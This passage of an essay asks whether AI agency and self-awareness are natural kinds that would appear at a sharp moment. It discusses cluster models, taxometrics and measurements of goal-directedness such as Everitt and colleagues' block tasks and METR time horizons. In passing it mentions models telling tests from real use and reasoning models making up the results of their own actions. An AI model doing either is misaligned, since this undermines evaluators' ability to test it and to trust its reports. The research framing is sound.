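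This prediction holds only if the essence controls behaviour as soon as it appears and the tests require little else. Suppose the essence is a procedure that compares the predicted results of actions with a goal. Models might acquire it in the fifth generation but be unable to keep track of a long task until the seventh. They would then respond to a devalued goal two generations before they passed the planning test. An essentialist could explain away any staggered result in this way, so she needs to state in advance what other abilities each test requires.

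A discrete essence can also spread gradually through a system. Each nucleus of neptunium-239 turns into plutonium in a single step, but it takes about 2.4 days for half the nuclei in a lump to change. A network might use the procedure when it plays chess but not when it writes code, and further training might extend it to other tasks one at a time. All five marks would then appear together within each task, but at different times for different tasks.

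In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) propose a necessary condition for agency that a system either meets or does not. A Class I system has no memory and maps each input directly to an output. A Class II system also responds to past inputs, but by a fixed rule. A Class III system's own activity changes the rule it follows. They claim that only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

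In a simulation, one example of each class received the same regularly rising and falling signal. A thermostat's responses stayed on two fixed lines. An ideal memristor, a circuit element whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, repeatedly traced the same loop. It had memory, but its rule was fixed. The third device, a memristor that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity, traced a loop that drifted.

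So a device far simpler than a language model can meet the condition, and the first system to meet it need not be an agent. The condition can only exclude candidates, and whether it excludes a particular one may depend on what we count as memory. If we count the third device's sensitivity as part of its memory, the rule that updates this memory never changes, and the device belongs in Class II. A deployed language model raises the same difficulty because its weights are usually fixed, but the text it has already produced affects how it treats the next input.

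### An essence that comes in degrees

The essence of agency might instead be how much a system's predictions of results control what it does. As that control increased, scores on all five tests would rise together without a jump.

The five marks might still reach their crossing points in different generations of models, because some tests are harder than others. Temperature alarms set at different levels go off at different times as a room warms, but always in the same order. The graded-essence view likewise predicts that another company's models would pass the five tests in roughly the same order. A model that passed the hardest test and failed the easiest would count against the view, unless something specific to the easy test explained the failure.

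As with temperature, people would have to choose a threshold before they could say which system was the first agent, but they could still discover which of two systems had more agency.

### Marks that are independent

If "agency" is a folk label, the marks need not be connected, and we should expect them to cross separately. Suppose each of the five is equally likely to cross in any of the ten generations, independently of the others. The chance that all five cross in a given generation is (1/10)⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so the chance that they all cross in the same generation is ten times that, or 1 in 10,000. The chance that they all cross within two neighbouring generations is still less than 0.3 per cent.

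A smaller coincidence would prove little, because the chance that at least two of the five marks share a generation is about 70 per cent. On average, the first mark would cross in about the second generation and the last in about the ninth. Someone who requires only one mark for agency would therefore count a much earlier system as the first agent than someone who requires all five.

The calculation assumes that each mark is equally likely to be crossed in any generation. Suppose instead that the company uses far more computing power for the sixth generation, giving each mark a 50 per cent chance of being crossed then. The chance that all five are crossed in the same generation is now about 3 per cent, roughly 300 times as high as before, even though no mark depends on any other. To rule out extra computing power as the explanation, researchers would need to know whether abilities unrelated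 to agency had improved just as suddenly.

### Clusters and mutual support

On Boyd's theory, an underlying cause may hold a cluster of properties together, or the properties may support each other. If an underlying cause produces each mark, the marks need not change faster than the cause does. For example, if a company gave each generation of AI systems slightly more practice at long tasks, all the marks might improve slightly. If the properties support each other, how the marks change depends on how strong that support is.

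The following model is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted its numbers to AI systems. Take two equally strong capacities, such as making plans and noticing when a plan has failed. Write *x* for the strength of each, on a scale from 0 to 1. *I* is training pressure, meaning how strongly training favours each capacity by itself, and *w* is how much each capacity supports the other. Then

*x* = 1/(1 + exp(−4(*I* + *wx* − 2)))

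Each capacity receives an input of *I* from training and *wx* from the other capacity. *x* is close to 0 when the total is well below 2, one half when it is 2, and close to 1 when it is well above 2. The number 4 sets how steeply *x* changes in between.

With *w* = 0.5, the support is weak. When *x* is one half, each capacity receives 0.25 from the other, so training has to supply only 1.75. As *I* increases from 1.40 to 2.10, *x* rises smoothly from 0.1 to 0.9.

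When *w* is greater than 1, *x* can jump. When *x* is near one half, an extra 0.01 of input raises a capacity by about 0.01. This adds *w* times 0.01 to the other capacity's input, which in turn raises the first capacity's input by that amount times *w*. These successive increases shrink if *w* is less than 1, so their total is limited, but they grow if *w* is greater than 1, so *x* cannot settle near one half.

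With *w* = 2, *x* is only 0.02 when *I* is 1 and 0.06 when *I* is 1.2. It reaches about 0.15 near *I* = 1.27 and then jumps to 0.99. If training pressure then decreases, the two capacities sustain each other, and *x* stays high until *I* falls to about 0.73. At *I* = 1, *x* could therefore be either 0.02 or 0.98, depending on whether it has already jumped.

If AI systems worked like this, developers trying to remove the capacities by further training would have to reduce the pressure well below the level at which the capacities appeared. A new model would start with a low *x*, so its capacities would not rise sharply unless the pressure reached 1.27.

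*Major Depression as a Complex Dynamic System* (Cramer, van Borkulo and colleagues, 2016) applies a more detailed model of this sort to depression. The supporting properties are fourteen symptoms, such as insomnia and fatigue, and the connections between them come from interviews with 8,973 twins. Cramer and colleagues made all the connections weaker or stronger, then gradually raised and lowered the level of stress. The number of active symptoms changed smoothly when the connections were weak but jumped when they were strong. With strong connections, stress also had to fall well below the level that had set off the depression before the symptoms disappeared. Cramer and colleagues conclude that depression can be a kind or a continuum, depending on how strongly its symptoms are connected.

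This is a simulation, and differences between people at one time may not show how symptoms affect each other within one person. But it does show that a jump does not require a model with only two equal capacities. Even a real jump can come with warning signs. Cramer and colleagues found that as a strongly connected network approached its jump, it recovered more slowly from small disturbances, so its state at each moment became more like its state the moment before. In the two-capacity model with *w* = 2, the warning sign is that a small increase in training pressure has over four times as much effect at *I* = 1.2 as at *I* = 1.

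A steep rise can occur without strong mutual support. With *w* = 0.9, *x* goes from 0.1 to 0.9 as *I* increases from 1.36 to 1.74, which would look like a jump if successive generations were far enough apart. *Modeling vulnerability and intervention targets in the Borderline Personality Disorder system* reports a similar result from simulations. Networks with weak or moderate connections became active over a narrow range of stress, but returned to inactivity in nearly the same way when stress decreased. A strongly connected network remained partly active for longer. A cluster theorist who expects a jump in AI systems therefore needs evidence of strong mutual support, and how *x* falls as *I* decreases may be better evidence than how it rises.

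### A crossing point for each use

If the boundaries of "agent" depend on people's purposes, then which system was the first agent depends on what the category is for, and each use of the word has its own crossing point.

Legal responsibility is one use. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer to solve practical problems. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it causes harm, its victims may have nobody to sue. Maritime law handles a similar problem, when a ship's owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies, by letting a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay for the damage. A court might likewise seize an AI system's money or software. For this purpose, what matters is that the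 court can identify the system and take something from it.

Someone forecasting a system's behaviour needs to know whether attributing goals to it improves her predictions. AI systems could cross the forecaster's line before or after the legal one. An ownerless program that traded shares by a short list of fixed rules could cross the legal line because its victims would have no owner to sue, yet anyone who knew the rules could predict it without mentioning goals. A model that planned months ahead under its developer's supervision could cross the forecaster's line, but victims could sue the developer, so the law would not need the model as a defendant.

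The crossing point for self-awareness would also differ between uses. A safety tester wants to know whether a model can tell a test from real use, while a doctor who consults the model wants to know whether it can recognise when it is likely to be wrong. A model could have either ability without the other.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that even a single definition of agency leaves several choices open: where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which variables to include when looking for the causes of its actions, what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The paper calls a set of such choices a reference frame. Suppose a developer gives a language model an external memory to record what has worked. If the memory is part of the system, the system adapts from one task to the next. If the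 system is only the model's weights, it may not have changed at all. Two researchers could then disagree about whether the developer had built a new agent or changed the surroundings of an existing program.

Kagan and colleagues object that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, and so no longer an objective feature of a system. That doesn't seem to follow. A train's speed depends on what one measures it against, but everyone who measures it against the track gets the same answer. The comparison would help Abel and colleagues more if they could say how to translate between frames, as physicists can for speed, but they have not yet defined frames mathematically. They suggest that we might choose between frames by how well each helps us predict or explain a system, which would limit the choice for a forecaster but not necessarily for a court.

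Different uses might also lead to nearly the same boundary. Agency would then be a bottleneck in Franklin-Hall's sense, a category that serves many inquirers with different aims. If courts, forecasters and engineers each needed a category for systems that carry out long plans without supervision, their crossing points would lie close together. A cluster of connected abilities might explain why one category served them all.

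### The predictions compared

| View | What researchers would find | What would count against it | Whether anyone could name a first agent or first self-aware system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete essence | The marks appear together and abruptly once the essence controls behaviour | Marks that cross far apart, with no missing ability to explain the delay | Yes, if the essence takes over the whole system at once |
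| Graded essence | The marks rise together without a jump, and different models pass the tests in much the same order | Marks that vary separately, or a jump with no jump in the underlying quantity | Only after someone chooses a threshold |
| Cluster with weak mutual support | The marks tend to occur together and rise smoothly | No tendency to occur together, or a jump that no sudden change in training explains | Only roughly, with many borderline systems |
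| Cluster with strong mutual support | The marks jump together and persist when training pressure decreases | A smooth rise, or the same path up and down | Yes, approximately, though members may lack some of the marks |
| Independent marks | Each mark crosses separately, apart from chance coincidences | Marks that share a generation much more often than chance and general progress would explain | One for each mark, but none for the category as a whole |
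| Purpose-dependent category | Different uses set different crossing points | One boundary that serves every use best, whatever people's aims | One for each use, once its users agree on a test |

These patterns can occur together. A system might have a cluster of planning abilities that improve suddenly together, while its separate ability to describe itself improves smoothly. Agency and self-awareness could also belong in different rows. For example, agency might have a graded essence, while "self-awareness" might cover several independent abilities.

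### From a natural kind to a sharp moment

The claim that agency is a natural kind implies a sharp moment at which an AI system first has it only if we also accept Ellis's contentious premise that there can be no smooth transition between natural kinds. John Locke accepted a similar premise in the seventeenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought there would be "gaps" or "chasms" between genuine species. He saw only gradual differences between the species people named, so he concluded that those species were conventional.

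Locke's reasoning shows that the premise can count against those who expect a sharp moment. If researchers found that AI systems acquired agency gradually, anyone who accepted the premise would have to conclude that agency was not a natural kind. To use the premise to argue that the sharp moment was still to come, they would need independent evidence that agency was a natural kind.

The inference fails without the premise. In the two-capacity model with *w* = 0.5, the capacities support each other, so each is evidence for the other, but they never jump. A graded essence can also explain its marks without jumping. Even the premise is not quite enough, because it rules out an atom between neptunium and plutonium but not a lump that contains more plutonium every day. Predicting a sharp moment requires evidence about the particular kind, such as evidence that its essence comes to control behaviour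 all at once or that its properties strongly support each other.

A sharp starting moment does not show that a category is a natural kind, either. Leibo and colleagues recount that the Whanganui River in New Zealand became a legal person in 2017. Its legal status changed on a definite date, but the river itself stayed the same. A couple also becomes married at a definite moment. Khalidi classes "married person" as a conventional category, although it supports some predictions, since married and unmarried men tend to differ in life expectancy and political views. Those differences do not arise from the exactness of the wedding date and could exist just as well if people became married gradually.

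Sudden changes don't always indicate a kind, even when they occur in the systems themselves. When a developer connects a model to a bank account, the range of things it can do changes instantly, but nobody could infer from this that the model makes long-term plans or knows its own limits. Access to a bank account is a real feature that some systems share, but perhaps few other features go with it.

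A sharp rise in test results may not reflect a sharp change in the system. Suppose a model passes a test only if it gets all of twenty steps right, and mistakes at different steps are independent. If its reliability at each step improves from 90 to 99 per cent, its chance of passing rises from 12 to 82 per cent. Several marks rising sharply together would be better evidence of a natural kind than one doing so alone, provided the tests were not all scored this way and the company had not suddenly used much more computing power.

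### Whether agency and self-awareness would cross together

Some definitions of agency settle in advance whether it can appear before self-awareness. If being an agent requires representing oneself, the first agent cannot come before the first self-aware system. If agency requires only goal-directedness and a choice between predicted outcomes, the order depends on how the abilities develop.

A warehouse robot, unlike a chess engine, plans better if it has information about itself, and moving around gives it that information. If this mutual support were strong enough, planning and self-representation could both increase suddenly at the same time. A language model, however, might learn its name and limitations from documents about it and report them accurately without making any plans.

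The support might also go only one way. In the two-capacity model, suppose self-representation helps planning with a strength of 2, but planning does not help self-representation. Neither capacity then jumps, because there is no feedback between them. As training pressure on both increases, planning reaches one half at about *I* = 1.63 and self-representation at *I* = 2. The capacity that receives help crosses first, even though it depends partly on the other. When support goes both ways but is unequal, the capacities can jump only if the product of the two strengths exceeds 1. With strengths of 3 and 0.2, for example, the product is 0.6 and both rise smoothly.

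Kagan and colleagues think Class III processing is probably necessary, but not sufficient, for the kind of self-consciousness that includes an enduring concept of oneself. If so, a system would meet their condition for agency by the time it became self-conscious in this sense. But a simpler form of self-awareness might not need Class III processing. A robot could use a fixed rule to record its battery level, treat the record as its own, and go to the charger when the level was low.

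Situational awareness may have no fixed place in the order, because it depends partly on the surroundings. If testers replaced a crude safety test with a more realistic one, a model might no longer know it was being tested, although it could plan as well as before.

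## How to test whether a category is a kind

Researchers can tell these patterns apart only if their tests measure agency and self-awareness. Scientists who study consciousness have a similar problem. An adult can report that she saw a light, but a newborn baby, an octopus or a patient with severe brain damage cannot, so the scientists need other signs of consciousness and some reason to trust them. In *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, Bayne and Shea propose a method for finding both. The method does not depend on anything unique to consciousness, and they illustrate it with the history of a liver disease.

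### The hepatitis example

Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. Investigators then studied which of these features occurred together. One variety of the disease spread in outbreaks, apparently through contamination with faeces. Another had a longer incubation period and no obvious chain of transmission, and investigators later connected it with blood transfusions. They found that different viruses explained these patterns, first hepatitis A and B and later C. Doctors still look for jaundice, but they now test for the virus and use the result to correct diagnoses based on symptoms.

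In what Bayne and Shea call the natural-kind strategy, an investigator collects the marks people associate with a category, then looks for marks that occur together and for dissociations, where one mark is present without another. The investigator then looks for the cause of this pattern and uses it to correct the original list. For example, a patient with yellow skin but no hepatitis virus may have gallstones, while someone who carries the virus and feels well is still infected.

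Other ways of validating a test lack this last step. If scientists accept a new test only because it agrees with the old signs, they can't use it to show that the old signs were wrong. If they accept it because a theory recommends it, the test is as controversial as the theory. They could also replace the old word with words for things that are easier to measure. Bayne and Shea take this option seriously, since scientists did something similar with heat and temperature, but ask for evidence that the old word covered two things.

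Bayne and Shea define a natural kind as any set of natural properties that cluster "better than chance for a univocal reason", meaning a single reason, which could be an essence, mutual support between the properties, or common descent. An investigator can therefore begin without choosing between essentialism and Boyd's theory. If she finds no clustering, or several unrelated reasons for it, the word for the category is probably a folk label or covers more than one kind.

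The strategy also affects which cases count as borderline. Bayne and Shea hold that membership in a kind depends on whether the process that produces the marks is at work, not on how many marks are present. A system with three of the six traits on Ngo's list therefore need not be half an agent. Something can be a clear member of a kind while most of its marks are hidden, like the infected person who feels well. Similarly, a model might choose by comparing predicted results with a goal, yet show almost no marks of agency because its developer lets it answer only yes or no. A borderline case would be a model in which this process was only partly at work.

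### Choosing the marks

The philosopher Ian Phillips objects that people disagree about what counts as evidence of consciousness, and that starting with different lists of marks could lead to different clusters. Bayne and Shea reply that the lists overlap a good deal. They also expect researchers to add marks as they go, so groups with different lists may converge on the same kind if there is one. They admit that nobody can know whether this will happen without trying.

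Taylor (2022), in *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness*, raises the problem of marks of consciousness that researchers wrongly leave out. In one experiment, psychologists briefly show people the word "hospital" and then ask them to complete "hos-" with any other word. The usual interpretation is that those who write "hospital" anyway did not consciously see it. But people avoid the word more often when the experimenter pays them to, so perhaps those who wrote "hospital" did see it and weren't confident enough to rule it out. If so, writing "hospital" should have been on the list of marks. If all the marks have one cause, researchers can find the missing ones by studying what else that cause produces. If there are two causes, Taylor argues, the omission may lead researchers to dismiss one of them, and studying the other won't correct the mistake.

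This could easily happen with agency. A list based on human agents will include returning to a task after an interruption, but it may leave out things only machines do, such as dividing a plan among hundreds of copies that each run for a few minutes.

A list based on humans can also include too much. All the nitrogen people ordinarily encounter is a gas, so someone might mistake being a gas for an essential feature of nitrogen. Once chemists understood what nitrogen is, they could explain why it is a gas at ordinary temperatures and a liquid when cold enough. Human agents tend to object when someone tries to change their aims. We would need to understand what produces agency to know whether this tendency is part of being an agent or depends on the circumstances in which we have observed agency, as nitrogen's being a gas depends on temperature.

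Agency and self-awareness are in one way easier to study than consciousness. Bayne and Shea say that if a way of processing information causes the marks of consciousness to occur together, it should be fairly straightforward to check whether a computer processes information that way. If the marks depend on something found only in living things, hard questions about machines will remain. An information-processing cause seems more likely for agency and self-awareness, since they concern what a system does and represents, though those who tie agency to metabolism would disagree.

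Agency is in another way harder to test than consciousness. Verbal report and memory are plainly different from consciousness, but planning is part of what many people mean by "agency", so tests of agency can agree for trivial reasons. If researchers measured planning and persistence with the same long programming task, a model that was bad at programming would fail both tests, and the scores would correlate even if planning and persistence were unrelated. To avoid this, each mark of agency needs a test that doesn't depend on the others.

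### Separating a category from a dimension

Even if the marks occur together, the systems that have them might form a distinct group or lie at one end of a continuous scale. The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed statistical methods called taxometrics to distinguish these two possibilities. Meehl first wanted to know whether people vulnerable to schizophrenia form a distinct category (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues 2020, *Dimensions over categories*).

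Suppose there are 1,000 systems, half of them agents and half not, and testers don't know which are which. Each mark occurs in 90 per cent of the agents and 10 per cent of the others, so it occurs in half of all the systems. Within each group, the marks are independent. Two marks therefore occur together in 81 per cent of the agents (0.9 × 0.9) and 1 per cent of the others (0.1 × 0.1), or 41 per cent of the whole sample. If the marks were unrelated across the whole sample, this figure would be 25 per cent. The excess of 16 percentage points is the covariance. It would be 25 points if the two marks always occurred together, so the correlation is 16/25, or 0.64. Within each group, however, the correlation is 0, because a system with one mark is no more likely than others in its group to have the second.

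The testers don't know which systems belong to which group, so they can't calculate the correlations within the groups directly. But they can sort the systems by how many of four other marks each has, and see how often the original two marks occur together among systems with the same count.

| Other marks present | Number of systems | Share that are agents | Covariance of the original two marks |
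|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 328 | 0.02% | 0.01 points |
| 1 | 148 | 1.2% | 0.8 points |
| 2 | 49 | 50% | 16 points |
| 3 | 148 | 98.8% | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 328 | 99.98% | 0.01 points |

The covariance is close to zero at both ends, where nearly all the systems belong to one group, and it peaks in the middle, where the groups are mixed. If each mark were instead a score that rose steadily with a single underlying quantity, the covariance would be roughly the same at every level. Graded scores are more informative than pass-or-fail marks, which can produce a peak in the middle even when the underlying quantity is continuous.

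Real data are rarely so tidy. *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity* explains that the marks should separate the supposed groups widely and correlate much less within each group than in the full sample. In *Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents*, the marks correlated at 0.31 in the full sample and 0.12 within the supposed callous group, but still 0.27 among everyone else. The analysis supported a dimension rather than a distinct category.

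Researchers used to judge such patterns by looking at graphs. Since 2007 they have had an index that compares the real data with two sets of simulated data, one generated by assuming a category and the other by assuming a dimension. The index runs from 0 to 1. A value above 0.55 supports a category, a value below 0.45 supports a dimension, and anything in between is ambiguous.

Haslam and colleagues collected 317 findings that used this index, mostly about personality and mental disorders. About 76 per cent supported a dimension, 17 per cent supported a category, and 8 per cent were ambiguous. The findings didn't clearly favour categories overall in any of the 17 areas they examined, which ranged from mood disorders to response styles. Among 185 findings that didn't use the index, 58 per cent supported a category, but Haslam and colleagues conclude that many of those were spurious.

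These findings show that a familiar name is poor evidence that a condition has a sharp boundary. The possible exceptions included autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder. Haslam and colleagues speculate that some of these categories arise because people follow distinct paths of learning. For example, if gambling makes someone more likely to gamble again, small initial differences could grow until people fall into two groups, much as strong mutual support produces a jump in the two-capacity model. The findings concern differences between people, so they don't show that AI systems differ only by degree.

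A dimensional result doesn't rule out a natural kind. It is consistent with an essence that comes in degrees, as with temperature, or with a cluster whose properties support each other weakly. Taxometrics also can't identify what causes a category, so an investigator who finds a category still has to look for its cause.

The method can wrongly indicate a category when the sample includes too many people from one extreme. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) simulated a trait that varied smoothly, with no categories. They combined 1,000 simulated people from the general population with 1,000 from the top one per cent, as a researcher might do by recruiting patients from a clinic. The index was 0.88, strongly favouring a category. When they drew all 2,000 from the general population, it was 0.47. Someone who compared simple chatbots with the most advanced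 AI agents, and left out the systems in between, could make the same mistake.

### What goes wrong with AI systems

Most of the widely used language models come from a few companies, so it is harder to gather a large sample of unrelated models than of unrelated people. A company's new models often share data and training methods with its old ones, and rival companies train on much of the same internet text. Suppose testers examine forty models from four families, and every model in a family has inherited the same marks. If two marks are unrelated and each has an even chance of occurring in any family, they will match in all four families one time in sixteen. The testers would then see a perfect match across forty models, which would happen by chance only about one time in a trillion if the models were independent.

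Counting families rather than models gives a more accurate sample size, but four families are too few for taxometrics. Even with 1,000 systems, the worked example had only 49 at the middle level, where the peak appears. Researchers could learn more by training many small models on different data, or by checking whether the marks change together across copies of one model saved during training. Running one model on a thousand prompts shows whether its marks occur together across situations, but the sample is still one model.

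General capability can also make unrelated marks occur together. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better at almost everything, including planning, translation and describing themselves. If two marks each correlate at 0.8 with general capability and have no other connection, they will correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. This matches the figure in the worked example, though neither mark here is specific to agency. Testers can check for this by including abilities unrelated to agency. If planning correlates with persistence no more strongly than with translation, they have no evidence of a cluster specific to agency. They could also compare models with the same general score, but that may remove a real connection, because planning ability may be part of what makes a model generally capable.

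A language model can also imitate the marks of feeling, which the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch called the gaming problem in 2023. Language models learn from human writing, in which people describe their feelings, so a model could produce the behaviour we treat as evidence of feeling whether or not it felt anything. The Transmitter's *Babies bees and bots on the hunt for markers of consciousness* argues that researchers need to supplement behavioural markers with others, such as neural or computational features.

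The gaming problem is less serious for some marks of agency than for consciousness. If a model imitates good planners so well that it produces workable plans for problems nobody has written about, it is planning, however it learned to do so. Imitation is more misleading when the mark is a self-report. People often write "I'm not sure" about difficult questions, and a model may have learned to write it about the same questions. A tester could give the model questions that people find easy but the model often gets wrong. If it expresses doubt about those, it probably has some information about its own reliability.

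The best protection against imitation is to find what causes the marks, as researchers did with hepatitis. AI researchers have an advantage over doctors because they can record everything inside a network and change any part of it. Suppose that disabling one process stopped a model from planning, revising failed plans and responding when a goal lost its value, but did not affect how well it translated. That process would be a good candidate for the common cause. If each mark depended on a different process, the marks would more likely occur together because of shared training or because they occur together in people.

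A jump in test scores can also come from the scoring, as in the example of the twenty-step test. In 2022 several researchers reported that some abilities appeared abruptly in larger language models. The following year Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that harsh scoring produced many of these jumps. GPT-3 models of increasing size seemed to acquire arithmetic suddenly when only completely correct answers counted, but the same models improved smoothly when the score reflected how close each answer was.

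Jason Wei, who had helped report the jumps, replied that people often care about getting a completely right answer. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tests, models did no better than chance until they could predict text well enough, even with smoother scoring. Harsh scoring therefore doesn't explain every jump. These models are now old, but the check still works. Testers can score the same answers both ways, and a jump that appears only under the harsher scoring isn't evidence of a crossing point.

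### From people to machines

In *Consciousness without biology*, Dung describes a proposal for applying the natural-kind strategy to one population after another. Researchers begin with adult humans, who are uncontroversially conscious, and find out which marks of consciousness occur together in them. They then test another population, such as infants or other mammals. They trust a mark more if it still occurs with the others and less if it doesn't. They continue until they reach disputed cases such as insects and AI systems. If the method were applied to self-awareness, researchers would at first trust saying "I" as a mark, since toddlers who recognise themselves in mirrors also use more personal pronouns. They would trust it much less in language models, which can learn to use pronouns from text alone.

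This leaves open how much a result in one population should count in the next. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* proposes that the answer should depend on how similar the two populations are in respects such as their bodies, internal organisation and way of learning. It builds these similarity judgements into a Bayesian model, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in.

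Suppose a mark is nine times as common in people who have a certain capacity as in people who lack it. A tester who is initially 50 per cent confident that a person has the capacity should become 90 per cent confident when she sees the mark. If the subject is a very different kind of system, she might count the evidence at half strength by replacing nine with its square root, three, which would make her 75 per cent confident. If she thought that evidence from humans had no bearing on the system, she would stay at 50 per cent.

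Choosing the discount is hard because a language model writes very much as we do but differs greatly from us in having no body. Which of these matters more depends on what causes the marks, which is what researchers are trying to discover. But a tester who states her discount at least lets critics challenge it and check whether a different one would change her conclusion.

Dung uses the natural-kind strategy to argue that silicon systems could be conscious. He imagines a "psychological duplicate", a machine made of ordinary computer hardware that behaves as a human would in every situation and has the same broad functional organisation. He argues that an ideal scientific investigation would conclude that this machine was conscious, partly because that conclusion would best meet the standards scientists use to choose between theories. Since we can already foresee this result, he thinks we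 should accept now that a machine could be conscious.

He also argues that ordinary people who met such a machine would feel compelled to regard it as conscious, and that their reaction would be evidence that it is. This argument is weaker, because people also attribute intentions to things that have none. Viewers of Heider and Simmel's film described triangles as bullying each other. However, people who had known a duplicate for years would have far more evidence than those viewers did.

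This sort of argument needs fewer assumptions when it is about agency or self-awareness, because someone who thinks consciousness requires living tissue can still accept that a machine plans or represents itself. But a duplicate has our functional organisation by definition, whereas a language model may share only some of our behaviour. The argument therefore shows at most that being made of silicon doesn't rule out agency or self-awareness. It doesn't show that any existing system has either.

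In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) compares the natural-kind strategy to the invention of the thermometer. The first thermometer makers had no accurate thermometer to check theirs against and no good theory of temperature. They began with what felt hot or cold and noticed that fluids expand as they warm. They could then use the fluids to correct their sensations, for example when lukewarm water felt cold to a hand that had just been in hot water. By comparing many imperfect measures, scientists eventually arrived at accurate thermometers and a sound theory.

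Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness science might succeed in a similar way, but not before people have built AI systems that many of them believe are conscious. He also doubts the results would apply to AI. Even if scientists agreed on a theory that covered every animal on Earth, applying it to AI systems would be a huge leap because they are so different from animals. Another problem is that very small programs can satisfy the conditions of most theories, although few people would call those programs conscious. Accounts of agency have the same problem. For example, a simple electronic device met Kagan and colleagues' condition.

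These doubts have less force for agency and self-awareness, because researchers don't have to rely on animals alone. Just as thermometer makers used the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points, testers can use the model-based and model-free maze programs, because they already know how each one chooses. A test of goal-directedness that gives the two programs the same score is a bad test. A robot that records its own battery level, and one that records only another robot's, could provide a similar check on tests of self-awareness. A test that fails on these simple systems isn't worth trying on larger ones, but one that works on them might still fail on a language model, which is far more complex.

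Schwitzgebel also points out that we could learn something from failing to find a single kind, as chemists did when they discovered that air is a mixture. If the marks of self-awareness fell into separate groups in AI systems, a tester who found that a model knew its own limits would still have to check whether it could tell a test from real use.

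## What has been measured in language models so far

A model that fails at a long task may lack the skills it needs, or it may have them and not use them. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so researchers who want to measure goal-directedness in language models have to test separately what each model can do.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as how far a model uses its abilities towards the goal it receives. They test a model on the parts of a task separately, and work out from the results how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. Its score is

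(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, chosen from up to five that are each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10 per cent. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. The score is how far the model gets from that average towards the height its measuring skill would allow, so a model that could reach 17 cm but only reaches 16 cm scores one half. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its skill allows.

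Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third task, the model also had to build these towers while some of its moves went wrong and stray Wikipedia passages interrupted it. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in the spring of 2025.

Most of the models were less than fully goal-directed on at least some tasks, usually because they took too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each only once.

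The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Two other tests gave a similar order, except for some of the Gemini models. One measured how persistently a model rebuilt a fallen tower, and the other measured how many readings it took when each extra reading helped less than the last. Ability alone doesn't explain the order. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building towers to a given plan, but it did no better than other models when it also had to make the plan.

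This is some evidence that gathering information, planning and persisting go together in language models for a reason other than skill. But the eight models come from only three companies, and all the tasks involved stacking blocks. Everitt and colleagues also had to leave out "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, because these often made up the results of their own actions. The order might be less consistent among thinking models, which companies now rely on for long tasks.

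In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigated grids with walls. Its moves got worse as the grids got larger or had more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, so the model was apparently responding to the layout and not just favouring certain directions.

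When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key about two-thirds of the time. These unnecessary pickups look more like habit than a comparison of outcomes, though the model usually ignored the key in the grid where the door had been removed.

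Arghal and colleagues also trained simple programs to read information from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They recovered a rough map of the grid, including the positions of the model and the goal, and several of the model's upcoming moves. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, as we would expect if the model represents outcomes and how to reach them. A stronger test would be to alter the map and see whether the moves changed to match.

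### How long a task models can finish

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a "time horizon" of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. That is almost six doublings in 29 months. METR later estimated a time horizon of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview.

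The horizon has been growing faster. In METR's January figures, it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, which would turn one hour into eight within a year. Even so, the curve shows no sudden jump from one level to another.

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable because its current test set has too few tasks that are long enough, so the measurements are least reliable for the newest systems.

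An average over many tasks can also hide sudden changes. If models became able to do each kind of task abruptly but at different times, the average would still rise smoothly. The smooth curve is evidence against a single jump on every task at once, but not against smaller jumps on different kinds of task at different times.

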